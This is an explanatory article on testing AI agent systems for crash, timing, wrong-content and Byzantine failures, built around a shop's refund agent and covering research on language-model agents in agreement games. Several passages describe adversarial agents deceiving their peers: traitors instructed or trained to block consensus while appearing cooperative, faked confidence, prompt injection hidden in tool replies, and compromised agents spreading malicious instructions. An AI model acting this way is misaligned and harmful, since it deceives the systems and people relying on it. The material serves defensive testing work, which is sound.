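# Testing AI agent systems for arbitrary, adversarial and compounding component failures

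## Agent systems, their components and the ways components fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage. The agent takes an action, such as looking up a record, running a search or sending a payment, then uses the result to choose the next one. Ordinary code around the model, which developers call the harness, assembles the model's input text, executes the actions it chooses and keeps track of the task. A larger agent system may include several models, many tools, a memory and one or more checkers, and any of these can fail.

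The field of dependability and fault tolerance, which covers how to build computers that keep working or stop safely when parts of them break, is decades older than language models. So far, engineers have applied little of it to agents. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* that current benchmarks assume tools respond correctly and on time. A high score is therefore not evidence of how well an agent works when tools respond incorrectly or late.

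### A refund agent

For example, an online shop might let an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle from order 4417 arrived broken. The planner, a language model, reads the message and queries the customer database, which returns a price of €60 and a delivery date of twelve days ago. The planner then queries the policy retriever, a search tool over the shop's written rules, which returns a passage allowing refunds for damaged goods within thirty days. The planner writes a plan to return €60 to the card used for the purchase. A second language model, the checker, reads the plan together with the order record and the policy passage, and approves or rejects it. If the checker approves the plan, the harness passes the planner's request to the payment tool, which moves the money and returns a confirmation number.

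Each of these five parts is a component, meaning a part that can fail on its own. The channel between two parts is also a component, because a plan can arrive at the checker truncated even when both models work correctly.

A language model produces only text, so it cannot query a database directly. Instead, it outputs a short structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments (here, the order number). The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

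The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and about a year later donated it to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The project reported that its main developer kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

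Under the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The agent's side, called the client, sends a call and receives a result. A failed call can return one of two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request was defective, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. The developer documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, says the model never receives it. A tool execution error comes back as an ordinary result with an error flag, so that the model can read what went wrong and try again. A server may also publish a schema for its results, which the client can use to check their form but not their accuracy. If the true price is €60, a result of €600 still passes a check that the price is a number.

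The protocol keeps no session between calls, so when one call depends on an earlier one, the model has to copy the right identifier forward, and it can copy the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, though its overview says the protocol cannot enforce its safety principles. The shop gives the job of refusing calls to the checker instead of a human.

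### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are near-synonyms in everyday English. Most follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

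Suppose a programming mistake makes the database tool misplace the decimal point in orders with a discount code. The mistake is a fault, and it lies dormant until a customer who used a discount code asks to return a €60 kettle and the tool returns a price of €600. The wrong price in the planner's input is an error. If the payment tool then sends the customer €600, that is a failure. If the checker compares the plan with the original card charge and rejects it, the error does not lead to a failure. A checker that reads only the database record cannot catch the error, because its copy of the price is also wrong.

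The same event, such as the database tool returning €600, is a failure at the level of the tool and an external fault at the level of the planner that depends on it. Iannillo and colleagues apply this reading at the point where an agent calls an MCP tool, so a tester can corrupt the tool's replies on their way to the agent without opening the tool's code. Avižienis and colleagues class an attack as a malicious external fault, which can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack in.

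Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied the three definitions to agents and found that an agent's memory needs more than the conventional software check of whether a stored record has changed since it was written. A note may be unchanged and still false, for instance because the model misread a page when it wrote the note, so a tester also has to check the note's source and meaning. They also measured how long a fault can precede a failure. Across 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred. A language model annotated the runs, and the study has no human agreement figures yet, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The early onset is easier to believe, since the model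 placed the fault within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the runs that had one. When the two differed, the model's placement was usually earlier.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sorted 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects into 34 types, spread across reasoning, orchestration, tool use and the runtime environment. The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data one part produced and the format another expected (28%), followed by changes in outside software the project relied on (22%). The faults came from closed bug reports and merged fixes, which probably favour mistakes a programmer can identify and repair, and seldom include problems such as a planner's poor judgement about one customer.

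### From crash to arbitrary failure

Distributed systems are programs whose parts run on separate machines. Courses on them sort component failures by how much the other parts can still rely on the failed one. The oudalab course slides list five types, given here from least to most severe.

| Failure | What the component does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Works correctly, then halts | The policy retriever goes down at noon and answers nothing afterwards |
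| Omission | Leaves some requests unanswered | The customer database drops one lookup and answers the next |
| Timing | Answers outside the permitted interval | The payment tool sends the money, but its confirmation arrives after the harness has stopped waiting |
| Wrong content | Answers on time with an incorrect result | The customer database returns €600 for a €60 order |
| Arbitrary | Produces any output at any time | The checker sends the planner an approval and the audit log a rejection of the same plan |

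The milder types are special cases of the more severe ones. A crash is an omission of every later reply, and an omission is a reply that comes infinitely late. Arbitrary failure covers everything, including the conflicting messages in the last row, which engineers call Byzantine faults. Severity here means how hard a failure is to cope with, while the damage depends on where the failure happens. Arbitrary nonsense in a thank-you note costs the shop very little, but a late confirmation can cost it €60.

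When the confirmation arrives late, the harness receives no reply in time, the planner requests the refund again, and the customer gets the money twice. Conventional software prevents this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment tool recognise and ignore a repeated request. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model generates each request afresh, so the second request may differ from the first and may no longer match a key computed from it.

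How easily the rest of the system can detect a failure matters as much as the failure's type. Lecture notes from UNSW divide crashes into fail-stop, where other components can detect that the component has halted, and fail-silent, where they cannot. Wrong outputs also vary in how easy they are to detect. A price of "banana" fails a format check, but an incorrect price of €600 is a silent fault because it is well formed and comes with no error signal. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents over MCP, includes a subtler case, an empty result with no error. If the policy retriever returns nothing, the planner may infer that no rule forbids the action. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

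The frequency of each type is harder to establish. Iannillo and colleagues classified discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. Among the failures they could classify fully, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error message, and 10% were late or missing replies. These percentages cover only reported failures. Silent faults are easier to miss, so their true share is likely to be higher than 19%.

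### Three questions and the tests they need

Deciding whether the refund agent is fit for use requires asking what happens if a component behaves arbitrarily, if someone chooses the worst input, or if many small errors add up or combine. A single test suite will not cover all three cases.

Testing for arbitrary behaviour means assuming nothing about what a component will do. No sample of behaviours can cover every possibility, so the test should examine what the rest of the system guarantees whatever the component does. For example, a tester might replace the checker with a program that approves every plan. If the payment tool still blocks any refund larger than the original card charge, which it holds in its own records, the loss on each order is capped, whether the checker fails because of a bug, a bad update or an intruder. However, Avižienis and colleagues warn that very conservative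 fault assumptions require more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which can make the whole system less dependable.

Testing with ordinary inputs is not enough when an opponent can choose the input. Suppose one customer message in ten million would lead the planner to refund an order that does not exist. A tester who tries 100,000 ordinary messages has about a 1% chance of finding such a message, and with honest customers the risk is negligible. But a fraudster who finds the wording can send it every day, so the tester has to search for it as the fraudster would, rather than measure the average over ordinary messages. Harmful input can also come from tools. *AgentCheck* lists hidden instructions in tool replies, a form of prompt injection, alongside timeouts and out-of-date values. These faults all reach the agent by the same route, but they differ in whether chance or an opponent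 picks the timing and content.

Agent systems need to be tested on whole runs because errors that look small when each component is tested alone can add up. If each of five steps in a refund is correct 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, about one refund in twenty contains a mistake. Real steps are not independent, so multiplying the component scores gives only a rough estimate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, found that failures compound nonlinearly with task length and that good results on sub-tasks do not reliably carry over to the complete task.

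An agent system can fail even when every component works as documented. Suppose the customer database lists prices with tax included, and the payment tool adds tax to any amount it receives. Each passes its own tests, but a customer who is owed a refund gets the tax back twice. Only a test that runs from request to payment reveals this error. Checking the final result isn't enough either, because an agent could refund the right amount after wrongly opening another customer's file. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that measurement should cover everything the agent did along the way.

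### Testing and assurance

Testing means running a system and observing whether it fails. Assurance means justifying confidence that it will not fail, or not too often, in situations nobody has tried. Avižienis and colleagues similarly define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", so a system that has avoided failure only by luck is not dependable.

Testing alone would take too long to show that a critical system is reliable enough. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if a system has run for some number of hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same number of hours again without failure is only about even. Critical systems on airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing that by observation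 alone would take around a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running side by side. The shop's target is far more modest, but the same rule applies. Ten thousand correct refunds in a row give roughly even odds that the next ten thousand will all be correct, provided the next customers resemble the last ones.

Aircraft still get certified because testing is only part of the evidence. Engineers also know in detail why the system ought to work, and set this out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them. This prior confidence makes each hour of testing more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, someone who is already 95% sure that a system has no critical faults can expect, after a failure-free test, about ten times as many further hours without failure as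 the test lasted.

That multiplier is hard to justify for a language model. The model's behaviour comes from training, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to gain the near-complete understanding of such components that classical assurance requires. They prefer to trust these components as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that engineers can understand fully. In the refund agent, one such part is the check in the payment tool that stops it returning more than the original charge. The check is a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can verify without knowing how the planner works.

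## Arbitrary failure and the guarantees of Byzantine fault tolerance

A common way to protect a computer against a part that gives wrong results is to run several copies of it and take a majority vote. The vote only works if all the correct copies start from the same input. A broken sensor might report 60 to one copy and 600 to another, so the copies would disagree even though each calculated correctly. Sending conflicting messages to different recipients is called equivocation. Byzantine fault tolerance is the set of methods that keep a system working when some of its components behave arbitrarily, including by equivocating.

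Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors cannot always reach agreement if one of them is faulty. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed they could.

### The Byzantine generals

The 1980 paper considers n processors, of which at most f (m in the original) are faulty, and nobody knows which. The processors send messages directly to one another. Messages arrive reliably and almost at once, and the receiver always knows who sent them. A correct processor follows the agreed procedure and reports truthfully, while a faulty one may send anything or nothing.

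Each processor starts with a private value, such as a sensor reading. By the end, every correct processor must hold the same list of values, one for each processor. The entry for each correct processor must be its private value, but the entry for a faulty processor can be anything. The procedure does not have to reveal which processors are faulty.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retells this problem as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. According to a note on the paper, Lamport had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers problem received because it came with a story. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. Each processor takes a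 turn as commander to build the full list of values.

Suppose there are three generals and one is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Two situations would produce exactly these messages:

- The commander is loyal and ordered an attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying.
- The commander is the traitor and sent "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who reports it honestly.

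If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. Because Lieutenant 1 cannot tell the two situations apart, he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" from the commander must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three parties if one is a traitor, even with unlimited rounds of messages, because the traitor can keep its story consistent.

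The refund agent can have the same problem. If the checker sends the planner an approval and the audit log a rejection, the planner and the log can find the conflict by comparing messages. But the planner cannot tell whether the checker sent conflicting messages or the log is misreporting what it received.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work, and the three generals would have solved a problem that has no solution. The same argument shows that 3f or fewer parties cannot tolerate f arbitrary faults. At least 3f+1 are needed, which means four parties for one fault, seven for two and ten for three.

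Four generals can agree on a plan even if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant tells the other two what it was. Each then follows the majority of the three reports, counting the order received directly, and retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three lieutenants may receive different orders, but they all relay them honestly, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

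With more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to relay the reports they receive from each other, which takes f+1 rounds for f traitors. Passing on a single order takes 9 messages with four generals and 156 with seven.

### Signatures and shared channels

The impossibility proof depends on a traitor being able to misreport what another general said. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, a traitor can still lie about its own orders or refuse to pass on those of others, but it cannot alter a loyal general's orders undetected.

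With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. Suppose a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. The lieutenants exchange the signed orders, which prove that the commander contradicted himself. They then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict, and act together. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures make this possible with any number of traitors, although the problem is only meaningful if at least two generals are loyal. If the parties then vote on their own results, the correct ones must still outnumber the faulty ones, which requires at least 2f+1 parties when f are faulty. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives the same figure for systems with signatures.

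The signature can be a simple arithmetic code if the only threat is random breakdowns, since a broken part is very unlikely to produce a valid code by chance. It has to be cryptographic to withstand an intelligent opponent. In an agent system, a signature shows which component sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is sensible. If a fraudster's text has misled the planner, the planner's harmful request will still carry a valid signature.

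A shared channel that delivers each message identically to everyone also prevents equivocation, because the commander cannot send different orders to different recipients. An agent system could approximate this by posting every message to one transcript that all the agents read, but they would then all depend on the software that keeps the transcript. Lamport and colleagues similarly note that if network messages pass through a switch, the switch may be faulty too, and the original problem returns. Even on a plain wire, a faulty device can send a signal halfway between 0 and 1, which some receivers read as 0 and others as 1.

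### Byzantine faults in real hardware

Ordinary hardware can equivocate by accident, although words such as "traitor" suggest an enemy. In *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, Driscoll, Hall and colleagues (2003) presented examples of these faults observed in practice. They wrote that many designers of highly dependable systems still misunderstood the faults, including whether they really happen.

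In one experiment, researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions, which flipped bits in its memory at random. Across many thousands of runs, several whole-system failures came from Byzantine faults, according to NASA's *Test Stories*. Most of these faults were timing errors, in which the chip sent messages slightly too early or too late.

*Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip* (Driscoll, 2021) explains how a small error of this kind can divide a network. Radiation flipped a bit in the register that set a chip's communication speed, leaving the speed slightly off. The chip sent every other node the same messages, but those nodes' clocks differed slightly, within normal manufacturing tolerances, so some nodes accepted the messages and others did not. The fault continued after the researchers removed the radiation source and stopped only when they reset the chip.

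Language-model agents could plausibly split in the same way. Two agents may read the same ambiguous message differently, or one may receive a shortened copy because its context window is full. A tester should therefore check what each recipient understood as well as what the sender sent.

### Replicating a service

The generals' procedures assume a known maximum delay, so that a party can tell when a message is missing. The internet has no such limit, and an attacker can slow a correct machine until the others treat it as broken. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed a method whose correctness does not depend on timing. It runs a service, such as a file system or a customer database, on 3f+1 machines called replicas. In outline, it works as follows:

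1. A client sends a request to one replica, the primary, which gives the request a number and forwards it to the others.
2. The replicas tell each other which request they received under that number. A replica moves on once 2f+1 of them, counting itself and the primary, match.
3. The replicas confirm to each other that they have reached this point. After 2f+1 confirmations, a replica carries out the request and replies to the client.
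4. The client accepts a result when f+1 replicas have returned it. At most f replicas are faulty, so at least one of these replies comes from a correct one.

A faulty primary might give the same number to two different requests. But any two groups of 2f+1 replicas share at least f+1 members, at least one of which is correct, and a correct replica will not endorse two requests under one number. If the primary stops responding, the other replicas time out and replace it.

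These messages carry signatures or similar codes, but the method still needs 3f+1 replicas because message delays are uncertain. With four replicas and one possible fault, a replica has to proceed after three answers, because the faulty one may never reply. But the missing answer may come from a correct replica that is slow, in which case one of the three is faulty. The two correct answers still outnumber it. With only three replicas, the system would have to proceed with two answers, one of which might be false.

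The method always keeps the correct replicas consistent if at most f replicas are faulty. Liveness, meaning that clients eventually get an answer, also requires that message delays do not grow forever. Castro and Liskov tested the method on a file system with a typical software-development workload. The replicated system took 26% longer than the same system without replication, but only 3% longer than the standard file service of the time, which had to write some data to disk before replying.

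The shop could use this method for its customer database. With four replicas, the planner would accept a price only when two replicas returned it, so one corrupted replica could not make it accept €600 instead of €60. But replication would not protect the customers' privacy, because any faulty replica could leak the records it holds.

### Trimming extreme values

Correct parties sometimes have good reason to give different answers, as when several sensors measure the same temperature. It may then be enough for their final values to be close. This allows a simpler procedure but still requires 3f+1 parties. Lamport and colleagues showed that getting generals to attack within ten minutes of each other requires as many generals as getting them to agree exactly.

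*Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) sets two conditions for approximate agreement. The correct parties' final values must be within a chosen distance of each other, and each must lie within the range of the values the correct parties started with. The second condition is a form of validity, the requirement that a group settle only on a permitted value. In each round, every party sends its current value to all the others, drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives, and averages the lowest remaining value with every f-th value after it.

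Suppose seven agents estimate the value of a scratched coffee machine, and two of them may send false values. The five correct agents estimate €52, €56, €60, €64 and €68. The two faulty agents send different numbers to different agents to keep the correct agents' estimates from converging. Each correct agent receives seven values, including its own, and drops the two highest and two lowest. It then averages the lowest and highest of the remaining three.

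| Correct agent | Starting value | Values from the two liars | Values left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €52 | €0, €0 | €52, €56, €60 | €56 |
| B | €56 | €1,000, €1,000 | €60, €64, €68 | €64 |
| C | €60 | €0, €1,000 | €56, €60, €64 | €60 |
| D | €64 | €0, €1,000 | €56, €60, €64 | €60 |
| E | €68 | €0, €1,000 | €56, €60, €64 | €60 |

The gap between the highest and lowest correct values falls from €16 to €8. It at least halves in every round, so after four rounds the correct agents are within €1 of each other. If they had averaged all seven numbers, agent A would have got about €43 and agent B about €329.

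Trimming limits the liars' influence but does not remove it. If both liars send €52 to everyone, all five correct agents settle on €56, even though their own estimates average €60. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) also notes that an opponent could evade this kind of filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

The procedure works with seven agents only if the maximum message delay is known. Without a known maximum, Dolev and colleagues' version requires 5f+1 agents to tolerate f Byzantine ones, or eleven to tolerate two. Each agent can then wait for only n−f of the n values, so two correct agents may be working from quite different sets.

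### Agreement on a wrong value

None of these results guarantees that the agreed value is true. If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants can all obey a disastrous order and still satisfy the theorem. Lamport and colleagues say that when an input device is faulty, their solution can only ensure that all processors use the same input value, which may be meaningless.

Suppose the shop runs four copies of the planner that all take their prices from one database. If the database returns €600 for the €60 kettle, the copies can follow the protocol correctly and still agree to refund €600. Adding more planners would not help. The shop would still need to compare the price with the original card charge and have a rule for what to do when the two differ.

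Trimming has the same limitation. It keeps the result within the range of the correct agents' estimates, but "correct" means only that an agent follows the procedure. If a fault that no agent noticed makes the coffee machine worthless, the agents will still agree on a price of about €60.

A test of an agent group therefore needs to measure agreement and correctness separately. A high rate of agreement could mislead the shop, since a wrong answer looks more convincing when all the agents give it.

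### The assumptions, applied to language models

The guarantees rest on four assumptions that engineers can often defend for conventional hardware and software. Language models put each of them in doubt.

The designer has to know an upper limit, f, on the number of faulty parties, because the protocol's thresholds depend on it. If f+1 replicas are faulty, they can supply enough matching replies to make a client accept a false result. For machines that break at random, past failure rates give some basis for choosing f. Agents, however, read and act on each other's messages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions to others that trust it, so the number of faulty parties may grow while the system runs. Choosing a larger f gives some margin, but each additional fault tolerated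 requires three more parties. The limit can apply to each moment instead of the whole run, which helps somewhat. Dolev and colleagues' procedure allows different parties to be faulty at different times, which suits models whose mistakes come and go.

Correct parties have to follow the protocol exactly. A conventional program that takes a majority does so every time, but a language model prompted to do the same may miscount or be swayed by another member's argument. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) notes that the classical guarantees concern deterministic algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input, and that it is unclear how those guarantees carry over to models whose outputs vary. Anand and Pappas point out that the theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, not that agents following some other policy will agree. An honest agent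 that breaks the rules counts towards f just as an attacker would. The obvious remedy is to have the models supply only the values and leave the counting, trimming and signature checks to ordinary code.

The system must be able to compare correct outputs. Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic and to start in the same state, so that correct replicas return identical results. Two planners could write "refund €60 to the card" and "return the full price", and a program comparing the text would find no match. The system could then stall even though both were right. Asking another language model whether the answers mean the same thing adds another component that can fail. Comparing a few structured fields, such as the order number, amount and destination account, is safer. For values that vary between replicas, such as the time of a file change, Castro and Liskov have the primary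 propose one value and the others check it by a fixed rule. That would work for a refund amount, which has a clear upper limit, but probably not for the wording of an apology.

Finally, Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they suggest giving each one different software, a different operating system and a different administrator. Their method cannot mask an error present in every replica. Four copies of one language model share the same training, so a message that misleads one may well mislead all four. All four would then approve the same wrong refund, and a vote among them could not reveal the mistake.

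## Language-model agents in Byzantine agreement tests

Several research groups have replaced the processors in the classical agreement problem with language models. The theorems assume that a correct party follows the protocol, and these experiments show how far prompted models do. In the simplest experiments, the agents only have to agree on a number, and it does not matter which, so neither a hard question nor a conflict of interest can explain a failure.

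### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues gave each agent a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, sent it to all the others with a short justification, and then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run counted as valid agreement only if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

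A short program could win this game in one round by having every agent send its number and adopt the lowest one sent. But agents running on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open-weight models, reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no traitors. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Bigger groups did worse, with 46.6% success for four agents and 33.3% for sixteen. Most failures were losses of liveness, in which the agents ran out of rounds.

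Some prompts warned that the group might include traitors, although it had none. For the 14B model, this warning cut valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time agreement took. In a classical protocol, by contrast, the thresholds already allow for f faulty parties, and a correct processor follows the same steps whether or not anyone is lying.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a similar effect in a game where agents had something to lose. Each of four agents chooses "stag" or "hare". If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. Hare always earns 3, and stag earns nothing if anyone else chooses hare. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one word. When the agents could see only their two neighbours' words, and the prompt told them so, all four chose stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same words without mentioning it, all four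 chose stag every time. El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents were reacting to being told that information was hidden, rather than to missing it. However, the silent prompts also left out the number of players, and cooperation rose from 70% to 100% with those prompts even when every agent saw every word. Either way, the prompt is effectively part of the protocol, so a tester who rewords a warning needs to run the test again.

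### Adding traitors

Berdoz and colleagues then took eight honest agents running on the 14B model and added between one and four traitors, instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. A single traitor made the success rate collapse. The traitors mostly kept the group from agreeing on any number, and rarely got it to agree on an invalid one. For the online shop, a failure to agree is better than a wrong agreement, because a human can still handle a stalled refund, but the money from a wrong one has already left the account.

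The rules probably caused some of the stalling. The threshold for stopping is based on all agents, including traitors, so with three or four traitors who never vote to stop, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. With one traitor, six of the eight are enough, so the threshold does not explain why a single traitor did so much damage. The instructions to honest agents might explain it, because one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line would wait for the traitor indefinitely.

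Anand and Pappas removed the vote and had the agents play for a fixed number of rounds. Their 15 honest agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and succeeded if they all held the same number at the end. In theory, 15 honest agents can cope with up to seven traitors. With six traitors, they failed in all 30 trials, whether the game lasted 10, 20 or 30 rounds. With two, they succeeded in 20% to 70% of trials depending on the number of rounds, with no consistent trend. Each of those percentages comes from ten trials, so the differences between them mean little, but 30 failures in 30 trials are hard to attribute to chance. The results don't contradict the theorem, because prompting a model to move towards the bulk of the other proposals is not the kind of procedure the theorem guarantees.

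The stag game shows another way in which honest agents can end up making different choices. When one player always announced stag and then chose hare, the share of honest agents choosing stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second. The agents' written reasoning shows that they had noticed the lie, yet many kept choosing stag even though it could no longer earn anything. Agents running on Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good, while those running on Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing stag. Besides detecting a traitor, honest parties therefore need a common rule for what to do next, like the generals' rule of retreating whenever signed orders conflict.

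### Trimming the proposals first

Anand and Pappas also tested a version in which ordinary code trimmed the proposals before each model saw them. The code used the trimming step from approximate agreement, with f set to the number of traitors. The success rate rose to about 100%.

An operator seldom knows the number of traitors, so Anand and Pappas also fixed f, the assumed number, at six while the true number was zero, two or four. The groups agreed in every trial with the filter, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of trials respectively without it.

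Trimming extreme proposals is a defence against traitors, but it also helps when there are none. With 15 agents, the code removes six proposals from each end, leaving only two or three from the middle. Since every agent broadcasts its proposal to everyone, all the models receive almost the same short list before they produce a number, and they have little left to disagree about.

However, the attack was easy for the filter to handle. Anand and Pappas instructed the traitors to propose numbers near the ends of the range, which, as they acknowledge, trimming removes by construction. The traitors also did not know about the filter. Because they broadcast their proposals, they could not equivocate, and Berdoz and colleagues' rules exclude equivocation as well. Equivocation is what prevents three generals from reaching agreement when one is a traitor, so neither experiment tests the hardest part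 of the Byzantine problem. Anand and Pappas also define success leniently. The honest agents must hold the same number, but it need not be a permitted one, so a group that traitors had moved to 49 would pass.

This filter also departs from the theory behind it. In the procedure of Dolev and colleagues, code trims the values and then calculates the next one. Here the model chooses the next value and can choose one outside the trimmed list, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

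Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested a similar filter against stronger opposition. Three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and one traitor chose positions from 0 to 20, and the honest agents had ten rounds to reach the same position. In theory, four agents are enough to tolerate one traitor. With no attack and no filter, the honest agents reached the same position in 46% of games.

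| Traitor's behaviour | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses positions at random | 30% | 66% |
| Chooses the extreme farthest from the group | 24% | 37% |
| Follows a prompt to prevent agreement | 32% | 47% |
| Trained to prevent agreement | 14% | 23% |

The filter helped against every traitor, but the group still failed in about three-quarters of games against a trained traitor. That traitor was trained without the filter, so one trained against it might do even better.

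The small size of the group also weakens the filter. Each agent receives three proposals and keeps only the middle one, which can differ between agents. If the honest agents propose 4, 10 and 12 and the traitor proposes 20, the agents that proposed 4 and 10 each keep 12, while the agent that proposed 12 keeps 10.

### Six malicious nodes out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reporting that groups of seven language-model agents kept working with six malicious members, where the classical bound allows two. The agents answered ten school maths questions and ten questions from a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. With six malicious members, the groups got 70% to 90% of the maths questions right, depending on the shape of the network.

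But the "malicious" nodes received the same instructions to solve the problem as the honest node, and were not trying to mislead anyone. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest node's GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues chose questions on which weaker models tend to do badly, yet between 63% and 71% of all the agents' maths answers were correct before any discussion. One honest agent in seven can account for at most 14 percentage points of that, so the malicious nodes must have been right more than half the time.

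They did much worse on the safety questions. When every agent could read every other agent's answer, average accuracy rose from 27% to 74%. This means many of the weaker agents adopted a better answer when they saw one. When the agents were connected in a chain, the group got only two questions out of ten right. These results are useful evidence about groups of mixed ability, but not about traitors, who would not adopt the right answer on seeing it.

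Even if the six nodes had been hostile, the result would not refute the bound, because the bound concerns the worst possible adversary. A group can survive any number of weak adversaries, and Anand and Pappas's filter also kept working with more than seven traitors. The classical problem also requires the correct parties to agree with each other, which a single honest agent does automatically.

The main difference is in the task, because a lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, whereas an agent given a maths question can work out the answer and ignore its peers. The shop's planner can likewise check for itself that twelve days is less than thirty. But it has to rely on its sources for what the customer paid for the kettle, and if six of the seven give a false price, it cannot work out the true one by reasoning.

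Zheng and colleagues then designed a protocol that gives more weight to confident answers. In one version, each agent states its confidence. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. With the classifier and a fully connected network, accuracy rose to 100% from 14%, the level at which only the honest agent was right. The classifier needs access to the internal state of every node, including the malicious ones, but a real attacker would have no reason to provide genuine activations. The whole group also has to trust the classifier's output.

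### Agents that score each other's answers

Stated confidence is even easier to fake. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had four strong agents, two weak ones and one traitor work on 100 maths problems. The traitor sent bad answers and claimed complete confidence in them. Under Zheng and colleagues' protocol, in a fully connected network, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%.

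Lee and colleagues proposed a replacement called Self-Anchored Consensus, in which the receiver judges an answer without using the sender's confidence. The method requires that no agent have more than F unreliable neighbours.

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives, using a prompt that tells its model to solve the problem independently and compare.
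4. It discards up to F of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest.
5. Its model reads the remaining answers with their scores and either keeps its own answer or changes it. The agents then return to step 2.

Six rounds of this with seven agents take 91 model calls, compared with seven if each agent simply answers once.

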